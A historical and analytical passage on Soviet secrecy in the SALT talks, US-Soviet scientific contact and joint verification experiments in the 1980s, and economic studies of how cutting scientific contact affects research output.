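Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, described Semenov's approach in the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), an oral history based on interviews that began in 1989. He recalled that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had wanted to explore ideas informally with Semenov. Semenov instead appointed two members of his delegation to hold these talks with Garthoff. This let him avoid subjects in which he had little expertise and disown anything his aides said. Garthoff's account makes the Ogarkov story more plausible,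 though he cites caution as well as ignorance.

The American delegation also had secrets, although its members at least knew how many missiles their own country had. According to Garthoff, Henry Kissinger sent messages he thought only Smith would see, but Smith usually shared their contents with the other senior delegates.

### The Big Five

The people who did know met in a commission of the Politburo that became known as the Big Five. Detinov and Aleksandr Savel'yev, a Russian arms-control specialist, described it in their book *The Big Five* (1995). The name came from the five institutions that shared the work:

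- the party's Central Committee
- the Defence Ministry
- the Foreign Ministry
- the KGB
- the Military-Industrial Commission

Experts from the same institutions formed a working group below the commission, known as the Little Five. They drafted negotiating positions and tried to settle disagreements before the drafts went to the ministers and then the Politburo.

The Foreign Ministry was therefore represented at both levels. *Russian Military Role in US Russian Arms Control* (2024), a study by the American research institute CNA, treats the two groups as a model of how government departments can prepare for arms talks together. Dobrynin, too, said the commission had done the diplomats a great service.

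In a 1990 RAND report for the Pentagon, *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, Lambeth wrote that before Gorbachev, the Defence Ministry and General Staff had almost exclusive control of military doctrine and considerable control of negotiating positions. Civilian scholars at the Academy of Sciences' foreign affairs institutes had been shut out of defence policy for nearly two decades under Brezhnev, though by 1990 some hoped to influence it.

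The two descriptions are compatible, because a ministry can have a vote without having the information to use it well. CNA itself warns that the military can monopolise information and limit what civilians contribute. Dobrynin said, for example, that a diplomat had no basis for arguing if Detinov said that one missile should count as equivalent to another. Even Georgy Kornienko, a senior Foreign Ministry official who worked with the Five, seemed to Dobrynin to be unsure of his facts when they discussed weapons.

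Detinov also had a reputation to protect. According to the book's AbeBooks listing, he oversaw the creation of the group's decision-making mechanisms and took part in its daily work. He is therefore an excellent witness to how the system was supposed to operate, but not the best judge of how well it served the diplomats.

### Negotiating with American numbers

At the opening of SALT in Helsinki, Smith described the American forces in detail, including 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines. The Soviet delegates had seemed eager to hear the American presentation, but according to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*, its completeness probably took them aback. They did not respond in kind. Dobrynin claimed that the Soviet side never offered a figure for its own nuclear arms at any point in the talks. He said it waited for an American number, then accepted it or adjusted it slightly.

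One explanation is that Soviet diplomats did not have the military figures. A Soviet participant in SALT I told the American broadcaster WGBH that the early talks dragged on because the subject was at first "barely familiar to us". He also remembered strong delegations and unusually candid discussion of national security, so he was probably not trying to make the Soviet side look bad.

Van Cleave thought the vagueness was deliberate. He told the senators that the Soviet delegation avoided details throughout SALT I and repeated general principles while the Americans produced one proposal after another. His evidence was that American positions kept moving toward Soviet ones. He strongly disliked the resulting agreements and so may have overestimated Soviet cunning, but ignorance alone cannot explain the silence, because the delegation included many military officers, who could have supplied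 figures if Moscow had wanted them to.

The 1972 Interim Agreement avoided the problem because its text did not state how many silos each side had. The figure of 1,618 Soviet silos was an American count.

SALT II required more openness. In a memorandum signed with the treaty in June 1979, the Soviet government for the first time formally declared the size of its own strategic forces: 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, 950 on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The total of 2,504 was about 250 more than the treaty would eventually have allowed.

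American intelligence already had a good idea of these totals, but the declaration gave the two governments an agreed starting point, so they could not argue later about which launchers they had been counting. It also contradicts Dobrynin's claim that every figure was American. He was ambassador at the time and presumably knew about the memorandum, and he admitted in the same speech that he was exaggerating.

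### What counted as a heavy missile

The Interim Agreement also prohibited replacing light missiles with heavy ones but did not define "heavy". The Soviet delegation refused to accept a definition, so the United States announced its own, under which any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light missile, the Soviet SS-11, would count as heavy. This definition did not bind the Soviet government, which then replaced many SS-11s with the considerably larger SS-19.

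Americans worried about the size of Soviet missiles because a larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, records that James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, wanted SALT to reduce the Soviet advantage in throw weight, the weight of the payload a missile can carry. He feared that Soviet planners would otherwise realise one day that they could destroy the American missiles in their silos.

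The missing definition is more likely the result of a self-interested Soviet refusal than of the negotiator Semenov's inability to tell a large missile from a small one. The Soviet military knew how big its next missiles would be, and the American definition would have ruled out the SS-19. Semenov would probably have had the same instructions even if he had been better informed.

The two sides finally agreed on a definition of a heavy missile in SALT II, but too late to stop the SS-19, the missile that had worried the Americans. It was in service by 1979, so Moscow had less to lose from a precise definition. The treaty defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the SS-19, which was the heaviest light missile then deployed.

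### The argument over the Backfire

The Backfire dispute began with a genuine technical question. Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and it was unclear whether the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* traces the argument that followed. Croker, an American Air Force colonel, wrote the study for a State Department seminar in 1979–80.

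Early analysis suggested that the Backfire bomber might fly between 4,775 and 5,200 nautical miles without refuelling, enough to reach the United States but not to return. The first model fell short of that range, but a redesigned version performed better. It had a probe for refuelling in the air, but according to press reports at the time, the Soviet Union had no tanker fleet. Many Backfires went to the navy, and the plane was also well suited to attacking targets in Europe.

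American officials could not agree on how to treat the Soviet Backfire bomber. Right after Vladivostok, Kissinger told journalists that it would not count as a heavy bomber. Back in Washington, after Senator Henry Jackson's office raised the question, he told senators that it was still open, and then he approved including the plane. Schlesinger told the new American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that he couldn't count on getting away with this but should "try it anyway". In early 1975 the Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty that left the Backfire out, and the American draft included it.

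Johnson then asked for intelligence to support his case. The estimates gave the plane only a marginal ability to reach the United States, and the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency soon disagreed about it. The estimates left out refuelling because Washington did not want to discuss tankers, which its own bombers relied on heavily. Johnson concluded that he had a weak argument. By May the working group on definitions had become so bitter that he ordered his delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

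The dispute lasted until the final days before the Vienna summit of June 1979. The Soviet government then gave the Americans a written statement that it would not give the plane intercontinental range or increase its production rate. In the statement, the Soviets called the aircraft the Tu-22M and noted that Americans called it the Backfire. They did not count it among the 156 heavy bombers they declared.

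Reliable Soviet data on the plane's range might have shortened the argument. A visit to an airfield would have spared the Soviet diplomats some embarrassment, but no one could have learned the plane's range from it. Even perfect data would not have settled whether to count one-way missions or refuelling, and the plane had become a popular argument against the treaty in the United States. Croker did not consider it one of the major issues in SALT II.

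The American side could also create confusion on its own. *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, describes how the loss of a single word from the Vladivostok terms threatened an important American missile programme. Without that word, every long-range cruise missile on a bomber would have counted separately toward the 2,400 limit.

### Did satellites make the secrecy harmless?

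The argument that Soviet secrecy did little damage rests on American satellites' ability to count Soviet launchers without Soviet help and on the agreements the governments reached in 1972 and 1979. Van Cleave could tell the Senate that the Soviet Union had about 1,050 land-based missiles in operation when the talks began, and how the total had grown since. He complained that the United States had negotiated badly, but did not blame a lack of Soviet figures.

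This argument is strong for the numbers of silos and submarines but weaker for bomber range and missile payload, which are harder to judge from a photograph. The two longest disputes in this section were about range and payload. The Americans also could not learn from satellites what the Soviet military intended to do with its weapons.

Dobrynin said that if each side had known from the start that the other did not plan to strike first, many issues could have been solved "on the spot". Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, replied that he had not worried much about a surprise attack in peacetime, but had worried that in a crisis a Soviet planner might persuade the leadership that war was coming and that the Soviet Union would do better to shoot first. A well-informed Soviet diplomat could have explained his country's doctrine, which might have started a useful discussion, but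 he could not have promised how frightened leaders would behave.

The worst setback in SALT II had little to do with what Soviet diplomats knew about weapons. In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, took Moscow a proposal for deep cuts, and the Soviet leaders rejected it without a counter-offer. Dobrynin said Moscow had expected the proposal for about four months, and Vance confirmed that he had explained it to Dobrynin in detail on 21 March. According to Dobrynin, the leaders were angry that Carter had departed from the Vladivostok terms and had publicly supported Sakharov and other dissidents. By April the Americans had prepared a new plan based on Vladivostok. Gromyko later accepted that not answering Vance had been a mistake.

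## Field experiments: contact cut and restored in the 1980s

The United States cut most of its organised scientific contact with the Soviet Union in 1980 and began restoring it in 1985. By the end of the decade, American scientists had put seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site and measured the radiation from a Soviet warhead at sea. This period is the closest there is to a before-and-after test of how contact affected arms control. The test is flawed because Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and changed much more than the rules on scientists' visits.

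### What fell, and by how much

The first cuts came before Sakharov's exile. Shortly after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the State Department put off all high-level exchanges and allowed only selected working-level ones to continue, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov exile triggers reaction in US physics community*. A physics laboratory at Stanford postponed a joint conference. American engineers had built $10 million worth of power-generating equipment for tests at a Soviet facility, and it stayed in the United States.

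On 22 January 1980, police in Moscow stopped the car taking Sakharov to work. *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (Chronicle of Current Events, 1980) records that KGB officers got in and had him driven to the prosecutor's office, where an official read him a decree. The government sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and forbade him to write to or telephone anyone abroad.

The council of the American academy voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint meetings for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reports that some of the three opponents apparently wanted a longer suspension. The first meeting called off was a laser conference at the University of Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. Three other meetings were due in the next six months. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

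In Congress, Representative George Brown of California introduced a resolution on 29 January calling for a one-year halt to official and nonessential travel by Soviet scientists to the United States. It asked Americans to postpone similar trips to the Soviet Union but allowed for individual conscience. "We must not lock the gates permanently," Brown told a hearing two days later, according to the U.S. Congress' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980). The Federation of American Scientists proposed that individuals pledge not to join official exchanges until Sakharov returned from exile. Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, disagreed and continued a ten-year-old project on gravitational waves with a colleague in Moscow. He thought contact between individual scientists mattered most when other channels were failing.

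The government's own programmes shrank the most. A State Department status report from about early 1984, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, put activity under the surviving science agreements at less than 20 percent of its 1979 level. It blamed the American response to three Soviet actions: the invasion of Afghanistan, the imposition of martial law in Poland in 1981 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. The fall was very uneven:

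| Agreement | American participation in 1982 as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy | 75% |
| Health and artificial heart | 54% |
| Transportation | 50% |
| Environment | 45% |
| Agriculture | 21% |
| Science and technology | 11% |
| World oceans | 5% |
| Energy | 0% |

The academies' exchange of individual scientists was small by comparison. After 1980 fewer than 30 people from each country took part each year, and in 1983 only 26 Americans and 13 Soviets did, according to Physics Today. Some officials were content with this. In 1984 George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, compared Soviet researchers at American laboratories to the Trojan horse. The same fear of espionage had led the Pentagon to hold back unclassified papers in 1982.

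### The channels that stayed open

In May 1980, three months after suspending its joint meetings, the American academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. It had 16 members under Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology. An academy official proposed talks to the Soviet academy in June and again in August.

The Soviet reply went up to the party's Central Committee Secretariat, which on 16 December 1980 approved preliminary talks in Moscow the following month. Papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that five secretaries voted in favour, including Mikhail Suslov, who had once run the commission on foreign travel. The Secretariat told the Soviet academy to submit its choice of delegates and their instructions for approval. In its request, the academy had said that the Americans wanted to pass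 recommendations to their government without "excessive publicity". An exploratory meeting followed in June 1981, according to the National Research Council.

Both sides thus made an exception for arms control while Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and Sakharov was in Gorky. The cut is therefore a poor test of how contact between scientists affects arms control, because it mainly affected people who studied oceans, crops and energy, while the few who discussed nuclear weapons with their counterparts could continue to do so.

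Some seismologists also stayed in contact. Doel (2025), in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, notes that the 1972 agreement on the environment had produced a large joint programme in geophysics and seismology. American and Soviet seismologists were meeting in Moscow in 1982. Doel also reports that many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint work, and argues that this was partly the result of two decades of earlier investment in procedures and trust. Scientists who kept travelling are more likely to remember the decade that way than those whose programmes ended. But the argument about earlier investment is sound, because new contacts are slow to build.

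A second Soviet channel opened in 1983. That March, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a missile defence based partly in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet academy, responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the academy's Space Research Institute, was his deputy and later succeeded him. The committee's main American partners were the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by the physicist Frank von Hippel, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group where the physicist Thomas Cochran worked.

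*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives the participants' account of what followed. The participants know who did what, but they have an obvious reason to think their work mattered.

### The argument over Soviet test yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit several times.

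The accusation depended on how American analysts converted the strength of a tremor into a yield. Seismic waves lose more energy in the hot rock beneath Nevada than in the old, cold rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan, so a bomb in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal at distant stations than the same bomb in Nevada. Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the Soviet government kept its yields secret.

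The formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites show how large the error could be. Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum:

- In Kazakhstan, the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 log 150, or about 6.08.
- An analyst who applies the Nevada formula solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y and gets a yield Y of about 465 kilotons.

A legal test would appear to exceed the limit by a factor of three. The analyst must subtract 0.4 from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula to get the correct yield. If he subtracts only 0.2, his estimate is still too high, at about 260 kilotons.

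American officials made a correction, but many seismologists outside government thought it was too small. Better theory could narrow the disagreement but not settle it. Seismologists needed either a Soviet explosion whose yield they knew or measurements of how well the rock around the Soviet site carried seismic waves, and both required Soviet cooperation.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan was not interested. Charles Archambeau, an American expert on detecting tests, had meanwhile designed a system of seismic stations around the test sites that could verify such a pause.

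That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory, funded by private donors, to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel was there and offered to look for Western groups that might help.

In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow. Cochran, who had independently developed a similar plan, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet academy jointly run stations around the test sites at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and in Nevada. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking the government approval he needed, then signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman.

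American seismologists led by Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. With colleagues from the Soviet academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth, they began setting up three stations. They first measured the background noise at the surface, in one case on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site. The permanent seismometers went into boreholes 100 metres deep, away from the surface noise.

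Berger's team chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake specialists normally used. A recording from Norway in September 1979 shows why. Waves from a distant earthquake dominate it between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a sharp peak from a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. A country would find it harder to hide a small test behind an earthquake if its rival recorded high frequencies nearby.

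The stations resembled the black boxes that six scientists had proposed at Pugwash in 1962, except that the Americans chose the instruments and helped to run them. The stations could not settle the yield dispute directly, because the Soviet Union had paused its tests. The teams instead set off chemical explosions near the two test sites to measure how well the rock transmitted seismic waves. Yield estimates depended on this, though a small chemical explosion can't fully substitute for a 150-kiloton test.

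In this exchange, the Soviet government admitted foreign scientists sooner than the American government did. DeWind's contacts in the US administration helped get the equipment out of the country and secure federal land in Nevada for stations, but the NRDC could not bring the Soviet seismologists over until 1988.

The stations soon influenced Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House passed it in August 1986. The Senate took six more years to agree to restrict testing. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that paused American tests and required talks on a comprehensive test ban.

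Von Hippel and colleagues credit the Soviet display of openness with a "dramatic impact" on the House. The timing is consistent with this, since the House voted weeks after the Americans reached Kazakhstan. But the Soviet Union no longer existed by 1992, and its collapse probably did more to change senators' minds than the three seismic stations did.

### Two explosions that both sides measured, 1988

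The two governments ran the next experiment themselves. On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it at the test site. On 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk. The governments had agreed to keep both explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons, close to the treaty's limit.

The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments at the surface measured how fast the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave through the nearby rock, which scientists used to calculate the yield. Because the measurement took place within metres of the explosion, the rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismograph did not affect the result.

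Seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so seismologists could compare the tremor from Semipalatinsk with an independent measurement of the explosion's yield. They could not determine the correction exactly from one explosion, because the rock varies within a test site and readings scatter. But the two sides had lacked this kind of information since 1958, when the Conference of Experts relied on a single American test.

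In June 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed each side to make measurements at the other's larger tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December. Of the three experiments, this one has the clearest link to a treaty and depended least on private contact. Officials negotiated it, and government weapons laboratories supplied much of the expertise. The private stations may have made agreement easier by showing that foreign instruments near Semipalatinsk did no obvious harm.

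### A warhead on the *Slava*, 1989

Sagdeev and von Hippel started a joint study in 1987 on how to detect warheads and verify their dismantling. Sagdeev was thinking of the nuclear cruise missiles on American ships near Europe, which could hit Moscow. The Soviet government wanted a treaty to limit them, but American negotiators objected that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection.

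Cochran and Velikhov agreed in 1988 to run an experiment. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov got the use of the *Slava*, the flagship of the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, for one day. On 5 July 1989, the ship carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers.

The scientists tried two methods:

- **Neutrons.** Plutonium in a warhead contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked these up from as far as 70 metres away.
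- **Gamma rays.** Soviet and American physicists on board used germanium detectors to record the spectrum of gamma rays from the warhead. Different materials emit gamma rays of different energies, so a spectrum can help to show what is inside.

The trial showed that a detector could find a warhead without anyone opening the launcher, which weakened but did not remove the American objection. The scientists tested only one missile on one ship, knew where it was, and had its owners' help. A navy that wanted to cheat could surround the warhead with material that absorbs neutrons or keep helicopters more than 70 metres away. The Soviet physicists later told their colleagues that they had already flown the system over American nuclear-armed ships.

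### Advice on the Strategic Defense Initiative

Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build their own version of SDI. In the late 1960s a Soviet institute had suggested shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams, and in the early 1980s one of the heads of the missile industry wanted to put interceptors in orbit. The leadership asked Velikhov, who had developed high-powered lasers, to help review these ideas. The reviewers stressed that such systems would be limited and vulnerable.

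After Reagan's speech, Sagdeev led several studies for the Committee of Soviet Scientists. They advised the government not to copy SDI and to rely on much cheaper ways of defeating it. This repeated the 1960s argument that warheads cost less than the means of stopping them. Sagdeev and Velikhov's discussions of arms control with senior American physicists probably sharpened their case. But Velikhov had his own experience with lasers, and the earlier reviews had already found the weaknesses.

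The Americans also offered political advice. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, told his hosts in Moscow that SDI would lose its political support in the United States if both sides began cutting their missiles. His remarks, which Evangelista quotes, were a reply to the Soviet position that SDI made disarmament impossible. Stone thought such cuts would work better than more legal assurances about the ABM Treaty.

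The Soviet government followed this advice only in part. By March 1987 Gorbachev had offered to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty eliminating them that December. But Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, said in March that cuts in long-range weapons still depended on a strict reading of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Official Links Exit Visas to Key Research*. Nearly two years after Stone's visit, the Soviet government still held the position on long-range weapons that he had criticised.

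Visits did more to correct American beliefs about Soviet missile defence. In 1987 Velikhov took a group that included three members of the House to a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, but this one was far inland, and some Americans feared that it would direct a nationwide defence. The visitors saw that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion and that the radar's wavelength was too long for managing a battle. The radar was for early warning, but its location violated the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and demolition began.

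In July 1989, after the Black Sea trial, Velikhov took another group to a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet SDI. The visitors found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had been unable to detect a reflection even from a satellite with a special reflector. Hosts can choose what to show on a guided tour, so the laser visit proves little about what the Soviet Union had elsewhere. The radar visit is better evidence because the spacing of the radar's receivers was hard to fake.

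### Contact or Gorbachev?

There is a strong case for giving Gorbachev most of the credit. Velikhov and Sagdeev knew leading American physicists before 1985, and the Committee of Soviet Scientists was two years old when he took power, but foreign seismometers were installed near Semipalatinsk only after he took office, within sixteen months. He stopped the tests that the stations were meant to monitor, and he backed the loan of the *Slava*. He also took a political risk with the eighteen-month pause in testing, which Yakovlev acknowledged had brought him criticism at home.

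Gorbachev explains only part of the thaw, because the American side had started to want contact again before he took power. Reagan said in June 1984 that he was ready to negotiate new exchanges, and in the same year an American foundation gave the academy $3 million for work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues.

Gorbachev's approval also does not explain where the ideas came from. Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser, so a proposal from a conference in Copenhagen could reach Gorbachev within months. Soviet scientists had this kind of access because leaders respected them, and Evangelista lists it among the conditions that helped such cooperation. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention.

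Private contact mattered most in 1986, because the Reagan administration did not want a test ban and would not have sent seismologists to help verify one. Gorbachev could offer access to Semipalatinsk but needed Americans who would accept. The NRDC could accept within a weekend because Cochran was already in Moscow with a plan. Without him, Gorbachev might have made the same offer to another group or waited for the official experiment of 1988. Private contact therefore probably brought foreign instruments to the test site about two years sooner.

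The total amount of contact made little difference. The general exchange programmes had barely begun to recover when the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan. The next month the governments announced 13 new exchange agreements, ranging from medicine to sports teams, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S, Soviets OK Cultural Exchanges* (1986). In 1988 the academies were still exchanging scientists at up to 50 person-months a year, the low level of the early 1980s. On the first morning of the Washington summit in December 1987, eight members of the Soviet academy met some 37 Americans. Physics Today reported that only two of the eight, Velikhov and Sagdeev, had lasting relationships in the West.

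## Statistical studies: what happens to research when contact is cut

The academies' exchanges of the 1980s involved too few people for anyone to measure their effect on research. Economists have instead studied larger cuts and increases in scientific contact, which let them compare thousands of scientists who lost or gained foreign colleagues with thousands who did not. Their results mostly concern one way a restriction could hurt an arms control agreement, which is by keeping scientists on one side from learning what those on the other side know.

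### The boycott of German scientists

The First World War split Western science into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers (mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary). After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers to punish them for helping the war effort. The boycott shut German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those in 1924 and 1925. It officially ended in June 1926.

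*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how much the loss of contact during and after the First World War reduced the flow of ideas. The study began with the stamps Harvard librarians put on arriving journals. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s.

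Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in 35,126 papers published in leading journals between 1905 and 1930, counting only references to work from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of references to the other camp's work fell by 0.22 relative to the share of references to work from the author's own country. They call this a decline of about 85 percent.

The figure combines a fall in foreign citations with a rise in domestic ones, so it does not mean that the flow almost stopped. A simple fall cannot exceed 100 percent, yet the same calculation gives a decline of 131 percent for the very best research. The estimates imply that the other camp's share of recent references roughly halved, from about a quarter to about an eighth.

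Citations to foreign work from before the war did not fall in the same way as citations to wartime work, which suggests that scientists did not stop citing the enemy out of patriotism. An American who would cite a German paper from 1912 but not one from 1917 had probably not seen the later one. This is good evidence that the break in contact kept knowledge from people who would have used it.

### Difference in differences

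Citing less foreign work need not make anyone a worse scientist. To find out whether it did, Iaria and colleagues used a method called difference in differences, which most later studies of the subject also use. Suppose a government stops its scientists from working with colleagues in a rival country. The figures below are invented and give the average number of papers a scientist publishes each year:

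| Scientists who had worked with | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rival country | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| other foreign countries | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

After the ban, the first group's output fell by two papers a year. Output in the second group, which the ban did not affect, fell by half a paper, perhaps because everyone's grants shrank. Subtracting that half leaves 1.5 papers a year as the effect of the ban.

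Researchers often compare percentages instead. The second group's output fell by 10 percent, so without the ban the first group's would have fallen from 10 papers to 9. It fell to 8, so the ban reduced its output by one paper. The two methods give different estimates because the groups started at different levels, and the difference can be large.

Both answers assume that the groups would have followed the same trend without the ban. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend before the ban.

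American biochemists had relied on the best work from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. War could have hurt some fields more than others for reasons unrelated to contact, so Iaria and colleagues collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. Their results were similar when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

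Scientists who depended on the top 1 percent of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. The more productive half of scientists also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, partly because they had more papers to lose. Still, these findings suggest that isolating the best scientists is especially damaging. The Soviet Union isolated such scientists by not letting specialists with access to secrets travel abroad.

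### When the Soviet barriers came down

Soviet isolation differed from the boycott in that printed journals mostly kept crossing the border when people could not. American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but scientists did not always read the translations. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and two translated Soviet journals had already reported it in English.

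Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the share of American mathematicians' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Some of those papers were new, so the increase does not show how much the Americans had been missing. A better measure is the share going to papers that Soviet mathematicians had published before the end of communism, which rose about 40 percent above its earlier trend once Americans could meet the people who wrote them.

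Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Diaconis expected that they would solve it together.

Book translations followed a similar pattern. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) used data on 800,000 translations and found that the number from Western into Communist languages increased fourfold when communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, while the number between Communist languages fell by two thirds. An earlier draft (Abramitzky and Sin, 2010) put the Western increase at sevenfold, so the estimate depends on the method. The collapse also changed how publishers chose and paid for books, so freer contact with foreigners cannot explain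 all of the increase.

Long isolation also left Soviet and American mathematicians working on different problems. In the late 1980s the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. One American mathematician with Soviet contacts told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it involved sensitive data.

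These figures may help explain the quarrels over statistics at the Geneva talks of 1958 and 1959. The connection is speculative, because the figures come from thirty years later and describe mathematicians rather than seismologists. But Iaria and colleagues saw the same drift after 1914, when the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike.

### Who loses when contact returns

Freer contact also hurt some scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. They were unusually productive and worked in fairly few fields. Borjas and Doran followed 29,392 American mathematicians and compared those who had worked in the fields the Soviets favoured with those who had not.

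The study calculated a correlation between each American mathematician's mix of fields and the Soviet mix. A correlation of one, compared with zero, predicted 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in the period. Real overlaps were smaller. Among the ten Americans who had published most, the highest correlation was 0.63, and at 0.3 the predicted loss is only about a tenth of average output.

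The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the drop in the Americans' output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output greatly increased. This is surprising if new ideas make everyone more productive. The likely explanation is that jobs and journal pages were limited. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired mathematics faculty in 1991–92, while unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent.

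The result is a reason not to assume that contact benefits every scientist. It is less relevant to arms control, because Soviet physicists who visited for a week-long conference did not compete with Americans for jobs.

### The United States and China since 2018

The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into researchers' undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 at least 214 scientists had come under investigation, about 90 percent of them over money or activities linked to China.

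*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output in the main medical database fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's, and citations to that work fell by about 10 percent.

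Percentages matter here because the two groups started with very different citation counts. In the years before the investigations, a scientist with Chinese co-authors earned an average of 384 citations for a year's papers, against 114 in the comparison group. Afterwards the averages were 147 and 48. Both fell steeply because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. The first group lost 170 more citations than the second, mostly because it started with more. Its average ended about 9 percent lower than if it had fallen in the same proportion as the comparison group's, which is close to the final estimate.

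The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and the two groups had followed similar trends until then. The pandemic could still have affected the later years, since China's restrictions probably disrupted work with Chinese partners more than work with other foreign partners.

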